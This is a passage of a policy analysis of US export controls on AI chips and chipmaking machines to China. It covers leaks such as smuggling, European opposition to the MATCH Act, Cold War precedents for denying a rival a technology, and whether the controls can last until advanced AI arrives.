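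Smuggling is harder to measure. Epoch AI's rough estimates imply that smuggled HBM from 2025 and 2026 was enough for about 230,000 Huawei chips. The high price of Nvidia racks in China suggests that complete processors are also smuggled in, but far fewer than buyers want. Enforcement has therefore made smuggling more expensive but has not ended it.

| Leak | Approximate size | Can enforcement close it? |
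|---|---|---|
| Dies from foreign foundries | 2 million or more | Largely |
| HBM bought before the ban | Enough for about 1 million Ascend 910Cs | No, but future bans can come without notice |
| Smuggled HBM | Enough for about 230,000 Huawei chips | Largely, with South Korean help |
| Rented computing power | 1 to 1.2 million H100e | Largely |
| DUV machines already delivered | 340 or more | No, though it can limit their maintenance |
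| Published science, engineers and domestic invention | Not countable | No |

### What perfect enforcement could not stop

If no more chips, memory or machines were smuggled into China, and Huawei had no stockpile of foreign memory, Huawei would lose roughly 40 percent of its 2026 output. But Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030 already assumes Chinese memory, so better enforcement against smuggled chips and HBM would not change that case. Only controls that slow the growth of Chinese factories could lower it.

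Chinese factories would still have the machines they bought legally. They could also keep learning to use them better, as SMIC and CXMT have done with multipatterning, and no inspector could prevent that.

Published science would remain available too. American export rules do not apply to published research, and much of the physics behind EUV has been in journals for decades. Chinese scientists also publish their own advances, such as Lin Nan's work on lasers for EUV light. Secrecy could slow the spread of new results, but it would also make research harder in the countries that imposed it.

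Engineers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. The United States already requires Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. It has much less power over a Chinese citizen who learned the work at ASML's office in China. The Shenzhen EUV project has relied on former ASML engineers, and if a servicing ban led ASML to lay off its Chinese staff, more such engineers would be looking for work.

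Companies can reduce espionage with better security, and governments can prosecute it, but export licences have little effect on it. A stolen design saves a rival from repeating failed experiments, but it does not provide the suppliers, trained staff or years of practice that good yields require. The same is true of most knowledge that engineers take to new employers, so these leaks are likely to cut some years from the time China needs to develop EUV, but not all of it.

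Domestic invention is the hardest to prevent because scarcity encourages it, as it did with Huawei's chip that needs no HBM. Controls can make such work more expensive by denying China tools and parts, but they cannot forbid it.

### Allies, retaliation and reversals

Whether the package is workable depends above all on the Netherlands, whose government opposes it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, reports that the government objects to the MATCH Act's reach over ASML. The foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said during a visit to Beijing on 25 November that the Dutch were focused on preventing the act from passing. They would rather judge sales case by case than ban whole categories.

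Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales* reports that a French minister promised a response if the act hurt European companies.

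ASML has a lot to lose, since China provided 29 percent of its sales in 2025 and should provide about 20 percent in 2026. Its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, estimated that a full ban on servicing would reduce revenue by 14 to 15 percent and operating income by 16 to 17 percent. His revenue figure probably includes lost sales of machines that customers would not buy if ASML could not maintain them, because other estimates put its Chinese service revenue at only $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year. American toolmakers respond that they have already given up this business while their foreign competitors kept it.

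Earlier disputes suggest that the Dutch might eventually adopt much of what Washington wants. They let ASML's EUV licence lapse in 2019 and restricted the better DUV machines in 2023. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a pro-Trump opinion piece against the act by amuse on X, says that after Washington imposed its own licences on two older DUV models, the Dutch government updated its rules and took over the licensing in 2024. Each step followed American pressure. But the Netherlands now has open support from much of the EU, and limiting servicing would cost ASML more than earlier measures did. The Dutch therefore seem more likely to agree to ban new immersion machines than to refuse nearly all maintenance.

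In early December 2026, the act was close to passing. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach it, along with the AI Overwatch and Chip Security Acts, to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. They had not released the final text, and the White House could still ask for changes. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise the matter with Donald Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

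China can also retaliate against the package. Beijing has called the MATCH Act "technological terrorism", and IO+ reports that China is expected to further limit exports of critical raw materials if the act passes. China also adopted decrees in 2026 that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to obey foreign sanctions. ASML could then have to break either American or Chinese law.

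Chinese limits on rare earth exports can leave foreign factories short within months, but a ban on selling DUV machines to China may take three years to slow chip production there. Allied governments would therefore be under pressure to relax controls long before the ban had much effect. Other countries can find substitutes for Chinese minerals, as they did after 2010, but prices stayed high for about five years that time. Stockpiles and new mines would make strict controls easier to sustain.

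Trade negotiations have already weakened the controls. In 2025 Trump agreed to suspend for a year a rule that would have extended restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted Chinese companies, as part of a truce in which Beijing paused new limits on rare earths. According to ChinaTalk, the United States has not substantially updated its controls on chipmaking machines since December 2024, after updating them every year under the previous administration.

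American policy on the H200 has been even less stable. Trump cleared the chip for China in December 2025 in return for a 25 percent fee. Over the next six months, the Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,000 H200s and comparable AMD chips, out of 3.4 million requested, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Tencent received approval for 150,000. If Nvidia and AMD had delivered all the approved chips, China would have gained at least as much computing power as Huawei's entire 2026 production.

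Few of the approved chips arrived. The records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). A Commerce official said in July that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia has since stopped them. Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy the chips probably limited shipments more than American policy did. If Beijing had allowed the purchases, these US-approved sales could have been a larger leak than the TSMC dies.

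Putting the controls into law would make such reversals harder, because a president could no longer relax them alone. But if Baumgartner's five-year limit stays in the final text, an act signed in December 2026 would expire in December 2031, more than a year before China could plausibly begin mass-producing chips with its own EUV machines.

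## How long have earlier attempts to deny a technology held?

Earlier attempts to deny a rival a technology have held for between about a year and several decades. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years. When the United States refused China some supercomputer processors in 2015, China built a faster machine without them the next year. But Soviet computers stayed years behind American ones through most of the Cold War embargo, and China has spent about fifty years trying to match Western jet engines. Making AI chips in volume is more like making computers and jet engines than building the bomb, although China is far more able to catch up than the Soviet Union was.

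| What was denied | By whom | How long the follower went without or stayed behind | Did the frontier keep moving? | What ended or preserved the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, from 1945 | 4 years | Yes, but one working bomb was enough | State priority and espionage ended it |
| Supercomputer processors | United States, 2015 | About 1 year | Yes | A Chinese processor ended it |
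| Milling machines for submarine propellers | CoCom allies | 3 to 4 years from the first Soviet approach | It hardly mattered | Two Western suppliers ended it |
| Computers | CoCom allies, 1949–1994 | Decades; mainframes were 7 to 8 years behind in the 1980s | Yes, very fast | The Soviet economy, and to some extent the embargo, preserved it |
| High-performance jet engines | United States and Europe | About 50 years of trying | Yes, more slowly | The difficulty of making them preserved it |

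### One bomb and one supercomputer

The United States first tested an atomic bomb in July 1945. In 1946 Congress banned sharing nuclear weapons secrets even with Britain, which had helped build the bomb. The Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949.

After Hiroshima, Soviet scientists knew a bomb could work. Spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave them details of the American plutonium design, which the first Soviet bomb closely followed. Stalin put the project ahead of almost everything else in a country the war had ruined. The scientists also had to build only one device that exploded, so it did not have to be cheap, reliable in daily use or as good as the newest American model.

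The Soviet Union got its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. By then the United States had more than a hundred, and by most estimates the Soviet stockpile did not catch up until the late 1970s, about three decades later.

China also responded to the 2015 refusal by producing a single impressive machine. At the time of the refusal, China's Tianhe-2 had been the world's fastest supercomputer since June 2013, according to eWeek's *U.S. Blocks Intel From Supplying Chips for Chinese Supercomputers*. It ran on about 80,000 Intel processors. Fox Business' *The U.S. Government Crushes Intel Corporation's Chinese Supercomputer Chip Sales* reports that the Chinese government planned to install newer ones and raise its speed from 33 petaflops to over 110. The Commerce Department told Intel in August 2014 that it needed a licence for such sales, then refused to grant one, Intel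 confirmed to The Register (2015). American agencies believed China was using its supercomputers for "nuclear explosive activities".

In June 2016 China announced the Sunway TaihuLight, a 93-petaflop supercomputer and the first Chinese record-holder to use only Chinese-made processors, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How China built world's fastest computer without US chips* (2016). It was nearly three times as fast as Tianhe-2, although somewhat slower than that machine's planned upgrade. A meeting report by the US National Security Agency and Department of Energy concluded that China had reached "near-peer status" in high-performance computing.

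The 2015 ban probably did not lead China to develop TaihuLight's processor. Designing a processor and building a supercomputer around it takes several years, so the work must have begun well before then. The ban mainly removed an alternative that China would otherwise have kept using.

TaihuLight's processor was also behind the frontier, using a 28 nm design when SMIC's rivals were already making 16 nm chips. China made up for this by connecting tens of thousands of the processors in one government-funded machine. That let China match the United States in its largest cluster, but not in chip quality or production capacity. The United States retook first place in 2018 with Summit.

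### Soviet computers and the copying of IBM

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) was an informal agreement among the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. The United States set it up in 1949 in response to the Soviet bomb, according to ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*. Its members met regularly in Paris to agree on lists of military and dual-use technologies, including computers, to keep from the Soviet bloc. CoCom lasted until 1994 (*Hard Then, Harder Now*, 2025).

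The Soviet Union started close behind the West in computing. Its first stored-program computer, the MESM, began working in 1951, two years after Britain's EDSAC (Goodman, 1979, *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*). The country then fell behind partly by choice, because its leaders saw computers mainly as tools for scientific calculation, while American companies discovered a huge market for payrolls, accounts and other office work.

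The first large commercial computer with transistors appeared in the United States in 1958, and the Soviet M-220 followed in late 1964. Soviet factories made perhaps 3,000 of the M-220 and its predecessor over about 15 years, while IBM built more than 14,000 computers in a single series between 1960 and 1963. Goodman thinks the Soviet military could have had better computers sooner if it had pressed for them.

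In 1964 IBM announced its System/360, a family of computers in which programs written for a small model also ran on the larger ones, so customers could buy a bigger machine without rewriting their software. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union began work on a similar family with its East European allies. East Germany argued for copying IBM's design so that the new machines could run the enormous number of programs already written for it.

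The engineers designed their own circuits to carry out the same instructions as the IBM machines, rather than copying the machines part by part. Goodman calls this "functional duplication". IBM and its customers had spent billions of dollars developing the software, but it was easy to get because thousands of organisations around the world had copies and East European countries had legally bought some IBM systems.

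The hardware was much harder. The project, known as Ryad, involved 70 to 80 research and production organisations and several hundred thousand people. The partners displayed six of the seven planned models in Moscow in 1973, and the largest did not go into production until 1977. The whole effort took about as long as IBM had needed to create the original.

By the time the first Ryads reached customers, IBM was already selling the System/370. The Soviet bloc then copied that too. CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) found that both generations of Ryad arrived seven to eight years after their IBM counterparts. The lag varied by product:

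| Product | Soviet lag behind the United States, about 1984 |
|---|---|
| Semiconductor memory | 3–5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 years |
| Minicomputers | 4–6 years |
| Mainframes | 7–8 years |
| Supercomputers | At least 9 years |
| High-performance disk drives | About 10 years |

These figures compare the dates when each side delivered its first unit. When the CIA also considered quantity, quality and price, it estimated that Soviet mainframes were about four years further behind.

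Companies outside the communist world shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983. The CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller, which would be about 60,000 to 600,000. Low volume also limited learning by doing, which American manufacturers credited for much of their high yield. Huawei and SMIC have similar problems. Their chips lag by about four years, but the gap in output is much larger.

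Buying a complete factory did not necessarily help. In December 1976 a Japanese company handed over a plant in Yerevan, in Soviet Armenia, that could make 120 million bits of plated-wire memory a year. The company itself had stopped making this type of memory that year. In its first 18 months the plant made fewer than 8 million bits, less than 5 percent of its capacity. The CIA blamed poor Soviet metals, not the Japanese equipment.

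Soviet organisations often struggled to use the computers they had. Factories earned rewards mainly for the number of machines they made, so they had little reason to help customers. Goodman cites an agricultural institute in Uzbekistan that used its Ryad computer three hours a day instead of the expected fifteen because the machine overheated in a room without air conditioning. A repair that took hours or days in the United States could take a year in the Soviet Union.

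The Soviet Union was still a dangerous military rival despite the lag. Its engineers could work around unreliable parts when the goal was important enough. Soviet long-range missiles carried three computers where American ones carried one, and by 1985 the CIA knew of no test mission that had failed because of the computers.

Soviet computers were improving, but the CIA expected them to fall further behind Western and Japanese ones, which were improving faster. The Soviet government wanted to equal the West in technology, economic strength and military power by 2000, according to the CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution*. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 with its computer industry still behind.

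### When a supplier breaks the embargo

CoCom had a strict list of controlled goods, but its members often made exceptions. By the 1970s, when relations with Moscow had improved, they were requesting thousands of exceptions a year. The Nixon administration let an American company sell the Soviet Union machines for grinding precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that American requests like this encouraged other members to ask for their own.

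The most notorious sale was illegal. In 1980 the Soviet Union wanted machines that could cut smoother, quieter submarine propellers. It approached the Japanese company Toshiba Machine through Tekmashimport, a trade organisation linked to the KGB, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case*. The Christian Science Monitor reported in 1987 that Toshiba Machine wanted the $17 million contract and worked with Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, to get around export rules. The machines reached the Soviet Union in 1983 and 1984.

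Toshiba had refused earlier Soviet requests but changed its mind after learning that French companies were selling the Soviets similar equipment in breach of CoCom's rules. Each supplier in an embargo gives up sales for a shared goal, so it has less reason to keep giving them up once it believes that others are cheating.

A Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives in 1988, but only for supplying parts and software after the original sale of the machines. The three-year limit for prosecuting the sale itself had already passed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*.

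American claims about the damage reached $30 billion. Merton points out in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* that this figure relied mainly on an exaggerated claim that the United States would have to replace all its nuclear submarines. Even a much smaller loss would have been large compared with a $17 million sale.

The sale mattered so much because the Soviet navy needed only a few machines to make better propellers, and did not have to learn to build the machines. If one lithography machine reached China in a similar way, it would help a Chinese laboratory study the technology but would add little to the country's output of AI chips.

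Even larger leaks did not always create a successful industry. Neither Czechoslovakia nor East Germany became a major chipmaker, although Toshiba allegedly sold Czechoslovakia a complete chip factory in 1979 and East Germany a more advanced production line in 1986. The allegations came from anonymous congressional sources cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Computer Technology Sales Are Cited in New Charges*.

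### Chinese jet engines

The commentator Aakash estimates in *Why Jet Engines Aren't "Made In China"* that China has tried for some fifty years to make jet engines as good as the West's. The United States and European countries have restricted military sales to China since 1989, but have sold it engines for airliners. Russia has sold it complete fighter engines.

Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues write in *Powering Proliferation* that China has had "mixed success" in trying to make military engines entirely at home. China now equips many of its fighters with its own engines, but its C919 airliner entered service with engines from an American-French company.

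A modern jet engine is extremely hard to copy. Some of its turbine blades work in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal. Manufacturers cast each of these blades as a single crystal, give it narrow cooling channels and cover it with a protective coating. An engineer who takes the engine apart can measure a blade's shape and composition but cannot easily tell how the manufacturer controlled the casting.

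Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that copying has become harder as weapons have become more complex. Before the First World War, Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's revolutionary Dreadnought. A century later, China struggled to match American fighter jets, even with the help of espionage and global trade. They use software to illustrate the difficulty in *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?*, published in War on the Rocks. At 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines, a million-line program would contain about 5,900 defects, and modern fighters run on several million lines.

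Critics think this argument applies to fewer technologies than it might seem. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) accepts it for the most advanced weapons but says that many important ones, such as cruise missiles, are much easier to master.

A high failure rate is also less of a problem for AI chips than for jet engines. A failure rate of 0.1 percent would be unacceptable in the engine of a single-engine fighter, according to The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019). A chipmaker can test its chips and throw away the ones that don't work, so SMIC can still sell AI chips when most of the ones it makes fail. The machines that make the chips are more like jet engines, since an EUV machine has to run reliably for months.

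### What separates short gaps from long ones

The Soviet atomic bomb and the TaihuLight supercomputer were projects with fixed goals. Each succeeded once the bomb exploded or the supercomputer ran, whatever the leading country did next. Soviet computer makers, however, were trying to match products that kept improving. A country that takes eight years to copy each new product stays about eight years behind, however faithful the copies are. It can catch up only by copying faster or developing its own products.

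Some technologies are so hard to make that a country can lag for a long time even when they improve slowly. Jet engines improve much more slowly than computers, yet China still needed decades to make good ones.

A government can pay almost any price for one bomb or supercomputer, but not for the millions of computers that factories, offices and laboratories need every year. The leader also gains the most from learning by doing, because it sells the most.

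Much manufacturing knowledge is tacit, meaning people learn it through practice and cannot fully write it down. In 1976 the Bucy Report, a study for the US Defense Department, defined technology as the know-how to design and manufacture a product, rather than the product itself. The Pentagon began to focus its controls on that know-how. According to the CIA, Soviet engineers who had an American microprocessor still needed one to four years to work out how to make a copy, whereas even a beginner could copy a program immediately.

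The number of suppliers matters too. American, European and East Asian companies could buy parts and materials they lacked from one another. Soviet factories had to rely on the suppliers that planners chose, and these often delivered too little or the wrong quality. Poor metal from one supplier crippled the new plant in Yerevan.

A large paying market helps the leader stay ahead. In the late 1970s IBM invested almost $1.4 billion a year in research and development, partly because its customers, unlike Soviet users, could switch to a competitor. But controls can take customers away from the leader. After a 1999 law tightened American controls on satellite technology, European companies gained business. The American share of the commercial satellite market was 25 percent in 2005, down from 73 percent in 1995, though Merton notes that it later recovered to about 50 percent, mainly for other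 reasons. Lewis, in *H200*, argues that controls on machine tools drove American toolmakers out of business, although strong Japanese competition was also hurting them.

State priority helps the follower most when the goal is narrow. The Soviet government could give a bomb or missile project its best engineers and materials, but it could not do that for every computer user. Ryad was somewhere in between. High-level support led to much better computers than the Soviet Union had made before, but it could not ensure good service or reliable parts everywhere.

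### How much of the gap did the embargoes cause?

A country can lag for decades under an embargo without the embargo being the main reason. The evidence for CoCom's effect is limited. In 1986 the CIA estimated that Soviet chipmaking was eight to nine years behind, but it said export controls were only "possibly" a factor and put more blame on Soviet production and management.

Other judgements are more favourable to the embargo. In *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, Marks (2023) credits controls with a critical role in the West's victory, but says they worked much better because the communist economies had chosen to trade little with the West. The economist Philip Hanson, who studied Soviet purchases of Western technology, thought the embargo had "probably" been an important constraint on Soviet military power.

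Soviet espionage provides indirect evidence that the controls mattered. By the early 1980s, about 1,000 KGB agents were looking for foreign technology, and the CIA said Soviet intelligence had obtained about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology the Soviet Union had acquired. The Pentagon calculated that Soviet acquisitions had reduced the American lead in microelectronics from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to 4 to 6 years a decade later. If so, a better embargo would have preserved more of the lead.

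The Pentagon's estimate is hard to reconcile with the CIA's figure of eight to nine years. The two agencies may have measured different things, since a country looks more advanced when judged by when it made its first working chip than by when it could reliably mass-produce them. The Pentagon also wanted stricter controls, which gave it a reason to emphasise the damage from leaks.

Comparisons with countries outside the embargo suggest that much of the Soviet difficulty had other causes. Japanese companies also copied the design of the System/360, and Goodman considers them the most successful at it. Their success shows that copying was not in itself a mistake, but it cannot separate the effects of the embargo from those of the economic system, because Japanese companies had paying customers and free access to Western parts, and Soviet manufacturers had neither.

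Germany and Japan face no embargo on jet engines, yet neither sells a leading fighter engine of its own design. Nikon and Canon could buy Western parts freely but never brought an EUV machine to market. China might therefore have trailed in both technologies even without controls, but it could have bought the engines and machines it was unable to make.

Buying foreign technology helps a country only if it can use it well, and the Soviet Union often could not. Years after Xerox sold it 4,000 photocopiers, a 1975 survey found that 85 percent of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand. *Hard Then, Harder Now* emphasises that Chinese firms have been much better at absorbing foreign technology and improving on it. This makes them more likely to develop their own replacements, but it also means they lose more when they cannot buy a machine. SMIC would probably have used EUV machines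 very effectively, so the controls may have harmed China more than CoCom harmed the Soviet Union.

Five cases are also too few to estimate how long denial lasts on average. They are famous because the result was dramatic, and a different selection could make denial look easier or harder. Including cruise missiles would add a technology that spread more easily. Including cases where a country quietly gave up on a technology would make controls look more effective, but such cases rarely attract attention.

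### Which cases do AI chips resemble?

| Condition | Closest precedent | How it applies to AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Soviet computers | Nvidia keeps improving its chips, although slower growth would make the target easier to reach |
| Volume and yield | Soviet microprocessors | Parity in output requires millions of chips a year at an acceptable yield |
| Tacit knowledge | Jet engines | EUV mirrors and light sources depend on decades of practice |
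| Suppliers | Jet engines | China lacks some of the specialist suppliers it needs, but has a much broader industrial base than the Soviet Union had |
| Paying market | Japanese computer makers | Chinese AI companies want more chips than domestic factories can supply |
| State priority and tolerance of cost | Atomic bomb | Beijing will pay for production that would lose money for a private company |
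| Copying | Atomic bomb for the prototype, Soviet computers for production | Former ASML engineers can help to build a first machine, but cannot replace its suppliers |
| Breaches by suppliers | Toshiba-Kongsberg | TSMC made dies for Huawei's shell companies, although it did so unknowingly |

Different measures of parity therefore have different precedents. China's first working chip from its own EUV machine would be like the Soviet bomb, and state priority could bring it fairly quickly. A very large cluster for one laboratory would be more like TaihuLight. To reach parity in output, China would have to make modern products in huge numbers while the leader kept improving, which the Soviet computer industry never managed.

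The most important difference between the Soviet Union and China is market competition. Soviet computer makers could sell almost anything they produced, and their customers could not reward good products or punish bad ones. Huawei has to compete with Cambricon and other Chinese designers for customers who can complain, switch supplier or rent foreign chips instead. The controls reduce that competition by keeping out Nvidia, but enough remains to give Chinese firms an incentive to improve, which Soviet factories lacked.

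## How long would denial have to last?

If advanced AI arrives by about 2030, as some forecasters expect, the controls need to work for only a few more years, and China is very unlikely to match American chip output by then. If it arrives around 2050, they would have to work for decades, and China could catch up in chip output before then. But a big lead in hardware does not guarantee a long lead in AI. Chinese models trail the best American ones by only about seven months, although American firms can use five to eight times as much computing power.

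### What the defenders want

Many defenders of the controls do not expect them to work forever. Smith and Burack (2025) write in *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake* that the controls were "never designed to be 100% effective indefinitely" and were meant to prolong the American advantage through a critical period in AI development.

Chris McGuire, a former White House official, describes the original reasoning in CFR's *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. In 2021 and 2022, Biden administration officials expected models to keep improving predictably as developers used more computing power. They reasoned that AI that seemed mediocre could become extremely good within a few years, so waiting for proof that chips mattered would mean acting too late.

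Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, has given a reason why a temporary lead might be enough. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he predicted in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. If only the United States and its allies had that many chips, they alone would have such AI for a while. Amodei wrote that they could use it to build even better AI and might make their lead last, though he said it was unclear whether it would.

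The controls have not kept China below that threshold. By late 2026 Chinese firms could use about 4 to 6 million H100 equivalents, though many companies shared them.

Anthropic has since set a more precise goal, a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Its *2028* (2026) argues that tighter controls and better protection of American models could secure that lead. China would then not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories, so it has a commercial as well as a strategic interest in this policy.

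### Comparing two dates

Let P be the year China reaches hardware parity, and T the year AI reaches the capability that supposedly decides the contest. The leader then needs some time, U, to turn that capability into a lasting advantage. Denial has lasted long enough if

P > T + U

The controls also have to make a difference. If China would have trailed past T + U without them, the controls achieved nothing by this standard. This condition matters most for access to computing power, which China could have increased quickly by buying Nvidia's chips.

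AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives two early dates for T. Its forecasters predict when an "automated coder" will exist, which they define as AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo's median is mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's is mid-2030. Both forecasts are about a year and a half earlier than in the previous update.

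AI Futures Project acknowledges that many other researchers expect slower progress. To show what a long timeline would mean, the comparison below also includes a case in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives in 2050. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The next table sets these dates against three of the earlier dates for parity in output.

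| Arrival of advanced AI | Parity in 2038 (early EUV, earliest) | Parity in 2044 (early EUV, central) | Parity in 2051 (late EUV, central) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder, mid-2028 | 10 years later | 16 years later | 23 years later |
| Automated coder, mid-2030 | 8 years later | 14 years later | 21 years later |
| AGI, 2050 (assumed) | 12 years earlier | 6 years earlier | 1 year later |

If the AI Futures dates are right, the leader would have at least eight years to make its advantage last, but China would already have caught up in two of the three cases if the 2050 date is right.

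However, the dates are for different milestones. An automated coder would replace people in one occupation, while AGI could do virtually all cognitive work. The automated coder could therefore arrive many years before AGI, and it would decide the contest only if it sped up AI research enough to produce much stronger systems soon afterwards.

AGI might follow an automated coder quickly, though. In a later update from AI Futures Project, one forecaster thinks this step is quite unlikely to take five years or more once AI also speeds up hardware research. If the coder arrived in 2030, AGI would probably follow by the mid-2030s.

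The later update also shows how much the early dates depend on a few uncertain numbers. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. He expects the speedup minus one to double every five months, so growing from 1 to 19 would take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from summer 2026, that gives spring 2028.

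Kokotajlo considers a present speedup of 1.04 roughly a lower bound. Starting from that figure, the same calculation gives about 45 months, which puts the date in 2030. A longer doubling time would also push the date back. With his central estimate of the present speedup, a doubling time of ten months would give early 2030, and the date would reach 2038 only if the doubling time were nearly three years. The group's forecasts also assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, without governments slowing it down.

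The date also determines which controls are useful. A ban on finished chips can affect models within a year or two, once companies run short of chips to install and train with. A ban on DUV machines may take three years just to slow Chinese factories, which is too late to affect a contest that ends in 2028. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* argues more generally that chip policy takes effect too late if AI arrives soon and matters little if AI arrives late. After a discussion with readers, its author conceded that export controls probably matter.

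### If no single date decides the contest

Kahl argues in QOSHE's *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that it is misleading to imagine one finish line and one winner, because the two countries are following different paths. Anthropic also rejects the idea of a finish line and expects a continuing contest. If they are right, there is no date T when the race ends, and a lead has value only while it lasts.

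Even a temporary lead can be valuable. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which is very good at finding security flaws. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in a month than they had fixed in all of 2025. Defenders who get such a model first can repair their software before attackers get a similar one. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, goes further and compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

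But benefits of this kind have to be renewed with each generation of models. Governments would have to keep deciding whether another year of controls would do more good than harm, with no date at which they could safely lift the controls.

The supposed critical period can also move. An American official quoted in Programmable Mutter's *America's plan to control global AI* put the lead at 6 to 18 months and said that "every minute counts". Amodei's date was 2026 or 2027, while Anthropic now expects transformative AI by 2028. The delay is small, and the AI Futures forecasts have moved earlier. Still, if the date kept slipping, a temporary policy would become permanent.

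### The cost of waiting

Whether the timeline is two or three years or at least a decade is fundamental to the debate over chip controls, according to the International Center for Law & Economics (2025). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman reach a similar view in Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If superintelligence is achievable, breakthroughs are hard to copy and China is racing, they would tighten controls as far as governments can enforce them. If AI progress levels off and breakthroughs are easy to copy, they think controls would help less and could even hinder the spread of American systems abroad.

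Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) bases its case for looser controls on the claim that AI scaling "seems to have hit a wall". That claim now looks weak, because AI Futures Project found faster progress in coding than it had expected, and Mythos Preview appeared less than two months after the article. The article's conditional argument still stands, though. If superintelligence is far away, the controls shut American firms out of a huge market for years without securing a decisive advantage.

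Banning chip sales also sends extra customers to Huawei, which might help China reach parity in output a year or two sooner. That benefit would come far too late if the decisive capability arrives in 2028, but in time if it arrives in 2050. Long timelines therefore weaken the case for banning chips more than the case for banning chipmaking machines, because a ban on machines delays China's own production.

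### Does China need parity?

CSIS argues that national chip totals are the wrong test, because China could keep up in AI by giving one laboratory enough chips to match the leading American training runs. Similarly, a country can deter a nuclear rival with fewer weapons.

Whether this works depends on how large those runs become. With a five- to eightfold gap in access, a run that used 2 percent of American computing power would take 10 to 16 percent of China's, which the Chinese government could probably arrange. A run that used 15 percent of the American total would take 75 to 120 percent of China's.

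GPT-4 took about 25,000 processors to train, but a leading model could need millions by 2030. CSIS thinks China's patchwork of smuggled, modified and domestic chips "will hit a wall" at that scale. Training one model across several data centres might help, if Chinese researchers can solve the technical problems.

So far, the small gap between Chinese and American models supports CSIS's view. AI Futures Project cites a Chinese lag of about seven months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. In January 2025, Amodei judged that DeepSeek's V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older. These are different measures, but neither suggests that the controls have left Chinese developers years behind.

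A large hardware gap can produce a short lag because AI improves so quickly. CSIS cites estimates by Epoch AI that computing resources were growing 4.6-fold a year and algorithms were improving threefold, or 13.8-fold together. If a follower has equally good algorithms but R times less computing power for training, its lag in years is

lag = ln R / ln 13.8

| American advantage in training computing power | Lag in models |
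|---|---|
| 5× | 7 months |
| 8× | 10 months |
| 14× | 12 months |
| 40× | 17 months |
| 190× | 24 months |

The present gap in access implies a lag of seven to ten months, close to the observed lag. The match is partly luck, since the growth rates date from early 2025 and the two sides differ in their algorithms and in the share of their chips they use for training.

Anthropic's goal of a 12- to 24-month lead is ambitious. By the same formula, it would require a 14- to 190-fold advantage in computing power. If Chinese developers had only Chinese chips, the gap in computing power would eventually approach the 30- to 40-fold gap in output, and they would lag by about 16 or 17 months. The lower half of Anthropic's range is therefore plausible, but only if the controls cut off nearly all foreign chips.

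Today's short lag does not prove that Chinese chips are good enough. Anthropic cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on American chips in Southeast Asia. It also accuses Chinese laboratories of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, and of collecting those answers through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Closing both routes could lengthen the lag without any change in Chinese chipmaking.

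More efficient training could shorten it again. Gradient Flow's *Why AI Efficiency Outruns Hardware Shortages* relays claims by Chinese firms that they can train comparable models on clusters a fifth of the size they once thought necessary. A fivefold gain that only China had would offset much of the present gap. The ratio between the two countries would not change if American laboratories adopted the same methods. Amodei expects companies to spend such savings on training smarter models.

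### Computing power beyond the training run

A laboratory needs far more chips than it uses for its final training run. According to CSIS, DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million processor-hours to train V3, while SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had about 50,000 Nvidia processors. That many processors could do the training in about 56 hours. Amodei says laboratories use their other chips for research and for larger, unfinished models.

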